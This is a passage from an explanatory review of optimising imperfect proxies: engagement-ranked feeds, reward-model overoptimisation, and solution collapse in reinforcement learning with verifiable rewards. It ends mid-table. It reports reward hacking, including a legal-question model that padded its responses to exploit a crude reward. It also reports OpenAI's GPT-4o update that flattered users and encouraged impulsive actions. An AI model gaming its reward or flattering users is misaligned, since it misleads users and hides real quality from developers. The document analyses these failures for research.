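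Overall, people use a platform much more when its feed is ranked by predicted engagement than when it is chronological. Facebook users moved to a chronological feed in 2020 spent 20% less time on the platform over the next three months, and Instagram users spent 10% less. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than those with ranked feeds. The damage, however, comes from dropping other considerations to gain the last fraction of a per cent of engagement. Researchers have plotted the whole curve of gains and losses for reward models, but only a few points on the curve for feeds are public.

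Evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues found that even large ranking changes usually shift broad measures, such as well-being or polarisation, by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, more than completed the whole feed-switching experiment on X. Most studies would not detect an effect that small, though it could still matter across a billion users.

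Facebook's internal research suggests that engagement is a poor guide to a post's value when engagement is very high. The company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. The 1% to 2% of posts that reached the most people were rated "good" less often than average and "bad" more often. This resembles the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

### Engagement as revealed preference

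Defenders of engagement ranking can argue that behaviour is the best evidence of what people want. Economists call this revealed preference and often trust it more than surveys, because people's answers may not match what they later do. Long-run figures support the argument. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the main reason for ranking this way is that users with engagement-ranked feeds keep returning at substantially higher rates. People who come back for years presumably get something from the feed.

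Returning to a platform is a different choice from reacting to a post. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted.

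Some types of engagement seem to reflect people's values better than others. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum weight, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score if every other action counted the same as a like.

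Epstein and colleagues suggest, as a theory for others to test, that this creates a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more. The theory rests on few replies. They made up 6.8% of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people, which would be about 65. The mismatch between feeds and values is better supported for Democrats than for Republicans. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

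Default settings also make behaviour hard to interpret. An internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues describes a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When it was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Both results count as revealed preferences in economics, but they suggest very different levels of demand for the same feature. The fact that most people stay on an algorithmic feed, which is the default on X, is therefore weak evidence that they would choose it.

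Engagement is some evidence of what people want, and few researchers claim otherwise. But this evidence doesn't justify treating every action as approval, or giving an angry reply many times the weight of a like.

### Surveys and mixed objectives

Practitioners writing in Lawfare argue that companies already look beyond engagement, because a platform has to stay healthy to last. Companies usually do this by adding terms to the ranking formula. In the example with three posts, suppose a model also predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worth seeing, 70% for the article and 20% for the insult. If that answer is worth 1 point and a comment is still worth 30, the scores become 1.50 for the photo, 1.75 for the article and 1.45 for the insult, which drops from first place to last.

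Meta has tested this on Facebook's short videos. A random sample of users saw the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and a model learned to predict the answers for everyone else. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's older rules marked a video as matching someone's interests, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model the figure was 63.2%. In a randomised test on over 10 million users, adding the prediction to the ranking had these effects:

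| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| High survey ratings | +5.4% |
| Low survey ratings | −6.84% |
| Total engagement | +5.2% |
| Violations of content rules | −0.34% |

Better survey ratings are unsurprising because the system was now optimising for them. The rise in engagement is more informative because it suggests that the old formula left out videos people wanted and so fell short even on engagement, its own target.

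In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Across 63,708 responses from 18 countries, the answers were better than likes, clicks or other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day. Using the answers to rank posts improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day experiment. But the question measures something the company wants, and a user who regrets the time spent on an app could truthfully answer "very likely". The experiment was also too short to reveal a reversal like the one Facebook saw after two years.

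Few people answer surveys, so a model has to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters, because "Do you like this post?" can get quite different answers from "Is this post good for the world?". Weak predictions can still help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

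Platforms can also reward posts that appeal to different kinds of people. A Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

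A company that adds objectives to its ranking formula has to decide how much weight to give each one. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find the weights that keep the most users in the long run. Experiments have to be large and slow, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data cover more combinations, but users who see different posts also differ in other ways, which makes the effect of the weights hard to isolate. Even if a company knew which weights maximised long-run use, it would still have to decide how much use to give up for a less hostile feed.

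### User controls

Platforms could leave more of the choice to users, but few people change their settings. Most companies at the workshop said only a few per cent of users use any control other than the follow button. One company had increased this share as much as tenfold by prompting people and making the controls easier to find. In 2022 research on Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

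Rarely used controls can still improve everyone's feed if a model learns from them. Facebook trained a model to predict when a user would dismiss a post, for example by clicking the X in its corner. Using these predictions in the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut the spread of inflammatory viral posts by 8% to 10%. But organised groups can dismiss or report posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much one person's reports count.

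### Court rulings on feed design

American courts have begun to consider whether companies are liable for how they design these products. In Los Angeles, a jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health by making their services addictive. The verdict was for $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June 2026, the judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July.

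On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed about 2,400 similar lawsuits to continue. They include claims by 29 state attorneys general, according to MediaPost's *Meta, TikTok Must Face State 'Addiction' Claims, Appeals Court Says* (2026). The companies' main defence is Section 230, a law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the court did not decide whether that protection applies. Four states were due to take Meta to trial on 18 August, demanding $1.4 trillion.

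These cases concern addictive design in general, so a verdict against a company doesn't establish that its ranking formula caused the harm. California's SB 976, which a judge declined to block in August 2026, addresses ranking more directly by restricting personalised feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than the company's free speech. In legal terms, the company expresses no message of its own by ranking posts this way. "Mirror" is less accurate as a description of how feeds work, since X's algorithm promoted political tweets its users said they did not want.

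## Reward models and the point where more optimisation does harm

Chatbot developers, like social media companies, optimise a score that only approximates what people value. The score comes from a reward model, a narrow AI system that rates a language model's answers in place of a person. Developers use one because tuning a chatbot takes far more ratings than they could afford to pay people for.

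To build one, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the usual method, which fits a score r to each answer with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. The single score has to cover accuracy, tone, safety and everything else people care about, so a valid proof and an invented one may get the same score.

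### Two ways to raise the score

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly collects answers and their scores, and adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

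Both methods move the system away from its original behaviour, and researchers measure the distance with KL divergence. For each answer the optimised system gives, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then average the results. A KL of 0 means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a simple formula, with natural logarithms and no tied scores:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

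The derivation starts by ranking the original model's possible answers by score and giving each a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n answers has a density of n × u^(n−1) at position u, so choosing the best of n makes that position n × u^(n−1) times as likely. The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio for the best of n. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

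### A large model in place of human judges

To find the point where optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and paying people to judge them all would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment in this field, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

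One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge". From 100 it chose a sentence about tornadoes, and from 30,000 an explanation of potholes. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34 and then rose to 0.55.

The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, though few people would. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not any gap between the large one and what people want.

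### Where the curve turns

Single questions give erratic results like these, but averages over many questions form a smooth curve. The researchers write d for the square root of KL and find that the gain in gold score fits one formula for each method:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly that rate falls. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

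| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. A developer who pays for every sample gets little for the money beyond a few dozen, well before more samples do harm. After its peak, the benefit declines slowly and disappears only at about 160,000 times as many samples as at the peak.

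The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the new results followed the predicted curve.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. This formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried predicted worse. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other.

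Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices, but these models also get worse with too much optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 to judge quality, finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

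### How the amount of data limits the gain

The 2022 experiment also showed that more comparisons help, without finding a formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. More exactly, they prove that

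gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, which they assume follows a bell curve, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question.

The proof has two parts, one for each limit. The first uses a standard inequality from information theory. For any positive number t, a system that stays within the KL budget must satisfy

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

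Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second part depends on how many answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing a different one brings no gain on average. The system can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N).

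Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair in a set of √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and ranks the whole set. Picking the highest-ranked relevant answer then achieves at least about 70% of the ceiling when K and M are large.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. If σ is 1 and 1% of answers are relevant, the gain is at most 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 100,000, so ten times the data raises the maximum gain by only about 20%.

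To test the formula, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new questions. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation between training sets. When a third of the labels were wrong, it explained about 95% to 96%.

A plain logarithm fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.2% for the square root of the logarithm. A formula proportional to M explained only 57%, so the experiment strongly rules out faster growth, but the exact shape is less certain.

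Based on this result, Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons can justify about ten times as many samples. Developers can use this rule to decide how fast to increase the budget but not where to set it, because the team found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

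The theorem sets a ceiling but doesn't predict a fall. In the case the team constructed to approach the ceiling, the proxy score is the best estimate the comparisons allow, so an answer missing from the data gets the average score. Optimising too hard against such a proxy wastes effort but does no harm. The fall in the 2022 experiment probably requires a reward model that gives high scores to answers unlike any in its training data.

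### Harmless and harmful errors

An inaccurate score doesn't always lead to a decline. If a reward model rates every answer five points too high, it still ranks them correctly, and best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with perfect scores. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this case to argue that the effect of errors depends on which answers they favour, and illustrates the point with five possible answers and two faulty scorers.

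| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A overrates two rare answers. Scorer B is almost perfect, except that it gives its top score to the worst answer, which is also the most common. Best-of-n then produces these average qualities:

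| Samples | Quality with scorer A | Quality with scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | less than 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 |

With scorer A, quality more than doubles before the rare bad answers start to appear in the samples, but with scorer B, every extra sample lowers quality. A limit on KL would help only with scorer A. Always giving answer e means a KL of 5.3, while always giving answer a means only 0.7, because the model already gave answer a half the time.

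*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways quality can change as n grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The paper also states a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once, whatever the true quality of the answers.

That is correct if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but not in general. Suppose the answers with scores in the bottom half are good, the next 40% bad, the next 9% good and the top 1% bad. The chance of getting a good answer is 59% with one sample, 37% with three, 70% with 20 and 37% again with 100. A developer who tried only two or three samples would wrongly conclude that taking more samples could only do harm.

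### Rare but enormous errors

A KL limit also fails if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error, which can be light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, become rare at least exponentially fast as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors become rare more slowly.

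Suppose a system raises its average score by one point purely through scoring errors. It could give answers overrated by 10 points a tenth of the time, or answers overrated by 1,000 points a thousandth of the time. The table shows the KL divergence each option requires. In the heavy-tailed case, the original model gives an answer overrated by t points with probability 1/t³, and in the light-tailed case with probability e^(−t²/2).

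| Size of error (t) | How often the system must use it | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 |

When a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a system can raise its average score with less KL divergence by exploiting larger errors. It can therefore reach any average score while behaving almost exactly like the original model and giving answers that are no better. When the tails are light, the KL divergence this requires quickly becomes too large. If the errors are light-tailed and also unrelated to quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing a KL penalty keeps increasing true quality, with no turning point.

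They then tested two open reward models, partly by scoring thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for texts with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. The team could not search every possible text, so they don't rule out heavy tails.

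If errors are usually light-tailed, the decline in the 2022 experiment needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are related. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes bell-curve errors on ordinary ones, and those errors vary twice as much as quality does. Almost all extremely high scores then go to ordinary answers that the model happens to overrate, because exceptional answers are even rarer. Selecting for higher scores eventually favours these overrated answers over better ones, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed. This explanation also fits scorer A, whose worst errors all favour poor answers.

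### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

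OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, much as a social media company weights likes and comments. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

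OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Results on its standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had added to training. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they came from a source other than those ratings.

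OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The failure also differs from the one in the 2022 experiment, because the update changed the mixture of signals rather than optimising further for one signal. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

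### Limiting how far optimisation goes

The most common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it worked no better than stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, the penalty raised proxy scores but not gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

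A penalty can also be too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately crude reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Despite a small KL penalty, accuracy fell from 50% to 7% while the reward kept rising.

The model was supposed to end each response with a line stating its answer, but its responses grew until they filled the space allowed, and most stopped before that line. The share of responses with a usable answer dropped from 90% to 11%, though the model had not clearly become worse at law. Counting the missing answers would have exposed the problem early.

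Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know this in advance, but a developer can estimate it after collecting some trusted scores. Khalaf and colleagues estimate it for best-of-n. They score a sample of answers with both the proxy and a slower, more reliable judge, then calculate the n beyond which more sampling would not raise the trusted score. For proxies that were wrong throughout, the method correctly selected no optimisation.

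The same team also tested a softer kind of selection, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the highest. In a simulation where the proxy's scores were wrong only for the top 5% of answers, soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with 50 or more samples.

Another practical advantage of best-of-n is that a developer who finds a fault in the reward model can replace it without retraining the language model. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a related economic case for training systems to predict accurately and applying people's preferences afterwards, especially when those preferences may change. This case depends on whoever applies the preferences doing it well. If that takes too much effort, Gans finds that building preferences into training can be better.

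### Improving the score

Other remedies try to make the reward model harder to exploit. An ensemble combines several reward models, so an answer needs good scores from all of them. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but as Wahi points out, they may all give higher scores to long answers or familiar phrases. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce this exploitation but do not eliminate it.

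Pessimistic scoring marks down answers whose reward-model scores are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to school-level mathematics problems, where ordinary best-of-n first raised and then lowered the share of correct answers. The method estimates the uncertainty of each score and subtracts it. An answer that scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.4 ends up with 0.5, so it ranks below one that scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, which ends up with 0.7.

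Pessimism is the opposite of the exploration rule for hiring, which added a bonus for uncertainty. An employer learns from interviewing an unfamiliar kind of applicant, but a fixed reward model isn't updated when the system picks an unfamiliar answer, so the risk brings no information. Pessimism depends on good estimates of uncertainty, though, and wouldn't help if the reward model gave a common answer the wrong score with high confidence.

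More comparisons also help, if they are new. In the 2022 experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The timing of the comparisons may matter too. Developers can collect them in rounds, asking people to judge the partly optimised model's latest answers and training a new reward model each time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gain from reinforcement learning. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, but did not test this. The calculation suggests that the benefit would come from training each new reward model on unusual answers that were missing from the previous one's training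 data.

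## Reinforcement learning that settles on one way of solving problems

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a language model without a reward model, which can misjudge answers. Instead, a short program compares the language model's final answer with the known solution, or runs its code against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Because the score is almost always right, training the model to score higher doesn't favour bad answers, as it can when a flawed reward model gives the score. The risk is over-commitment, in which the model settles on one way of solving problems and stops producing others.

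In GRPO, a common version of RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

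### How one method takes over

Training favours the method that the model already uses most, because that method appears in more of the sampled answers. This happens even though the checker gives every correct answer the same score, whichever method produced it.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and with a diagram 10%, and otherwise gets it wrong. Each option has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the simplest training rule changes each logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.3 and both methods have an advantage of 0.7 (ignoring the standard deviation, which affects all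 options equally). Algebra's logit therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 units, and the diagram's by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The table shows what happens as training continues.

| All correct answers | Algebra | Diagram | Wrong | Ratio of algebra to diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 |
| 67% | 50% | 17% | 33% | 3 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| 98% | 89% | 9% | 2% | 10 |

At first, algebra and the diagram both replace wrong answers. Later, algebra also replaces the diagram, although both methods are always right and algebra's only advantage was a head start. In real training, a rare method may not appear in the sampled answers at all, so training can't reinforce it.

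d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this effect on problems with several valid solutions. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Their checker recorded which solution each answer used as well as whether it was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three versions of RLVR on five kinds of task, and the variety of its correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After one version of the training, it did so for as few as 22.

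Much stronger models also repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. The Python problems had several hundred possible solutions on average, and about 500 attempts at each found between one and four of them. The team tested only the finished version of this model, so the result doesn't show how much of the repetition came from reinforcement learning.

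### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track the loss of variety with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words):

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each token. A model that chooses evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy falls to 0.33 when the split is 90% to 10%, to 0.06 when it is 99% to 1%, and to zero when the model is certain. Researchers average the entropy over all the tokens in the model's answers.

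Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. When nothing was done to prevent it, entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, which is known as entropy collapse. In runs of 2,400 steps, on average 76% of the gain in accuracy and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were over 93% and 94%, so the last two-thirds of training added very little.

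They found that one formula fitted the relationship between entropy H and accuracy R on test problems:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 34% when entropy is 0.6, 48% when entropy is 0.1, and reaches its maximum of 50% when entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 training steps to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about one percentage point.

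Cui and colleagues conclude that a model "trades" entropy for accuracy and stops improving when it has no entropy left. The formula is useful for forecasting but weaker evidence about causes. Any model that learns to solve problems will become more accurate and more certain, so accuracy and entropy could level off together even if low entropy weren't holding accuracy back. They acknowledge that other models and kinds of training data have shown different patterns.

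Some loss of entropy reflects learning. *BODHI* (2026) tested models on mazes, where a good model should be certain in a corridor because there is only one way forward. Models trained by reinforcement learning were more certain in corridors. But when the researchers blocked invalid moves for every model, the RLVR model did worse than one trained to imitate a stronger model, which suggests that it had also lost variety among the valid routes. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded a model only for low entropy, without checking its answers, and its reasoning improved.

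However, models can become more confident than their accuracy justifies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the confidence of models with the most severe entropy collapse matched their accuracy least well.

### Base models that win with more attempts

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, because a model's accuracy on one attempt doesn't show how many problems it could solve with more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

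On a test with two problems, a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt, 51% with two and about 94% with eight. Anyone who compared only single attempts would choose the first model, although the other can solve both problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models trained by RLVR with their base models, the same models before that training. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, the share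 of problems solved by the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. Tests of programming and of mathematics with pictures gave similar results.

The gap also grew during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. This is likely because a model can settle on a bad method as well as a good one. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes models that solve some problems more often after training but concentrate on wrong reasoning for others.

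With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. On programming problems, a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the full set of tests.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones. On one competition test, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could, and it was likely to produce the kinds of answers the trained model gave. Low entropy explained only part of the narrowing. When the researchers made the trained model's answers random enough to match the base model's entropy, it still solved fewer problems than the base model. Distillation did extend the range of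 problems a model could solve, because the model learned from a stronger teacher.

Whether the narrowing matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once benefits from higher pass@1. A programmer with good automatic tests can try hundreds of answers and keep one that works, so pass@256 may matter more. The narrowing also matters for further training, because training can only reinforce solutions the model produces.

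### Training that extends what a model can solve

A model's overall pass@256 can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes could be due to luck, since a model with a 1 in 500 chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

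Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training that continues after a problem is effectively solved. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row is then less than one in 600 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied. In their experiment, the share of training spent on problems the model already solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

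Training the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from those problems under GRPO, but this version gave every wrong answer a score of −1, which made the model's usual mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers.

They then designed a "gated" method that concentrates on problems where training can still raise pass@k. The table compares it with a rule that also puts extra weight on wrong answers but trains on every problem.

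| Model | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
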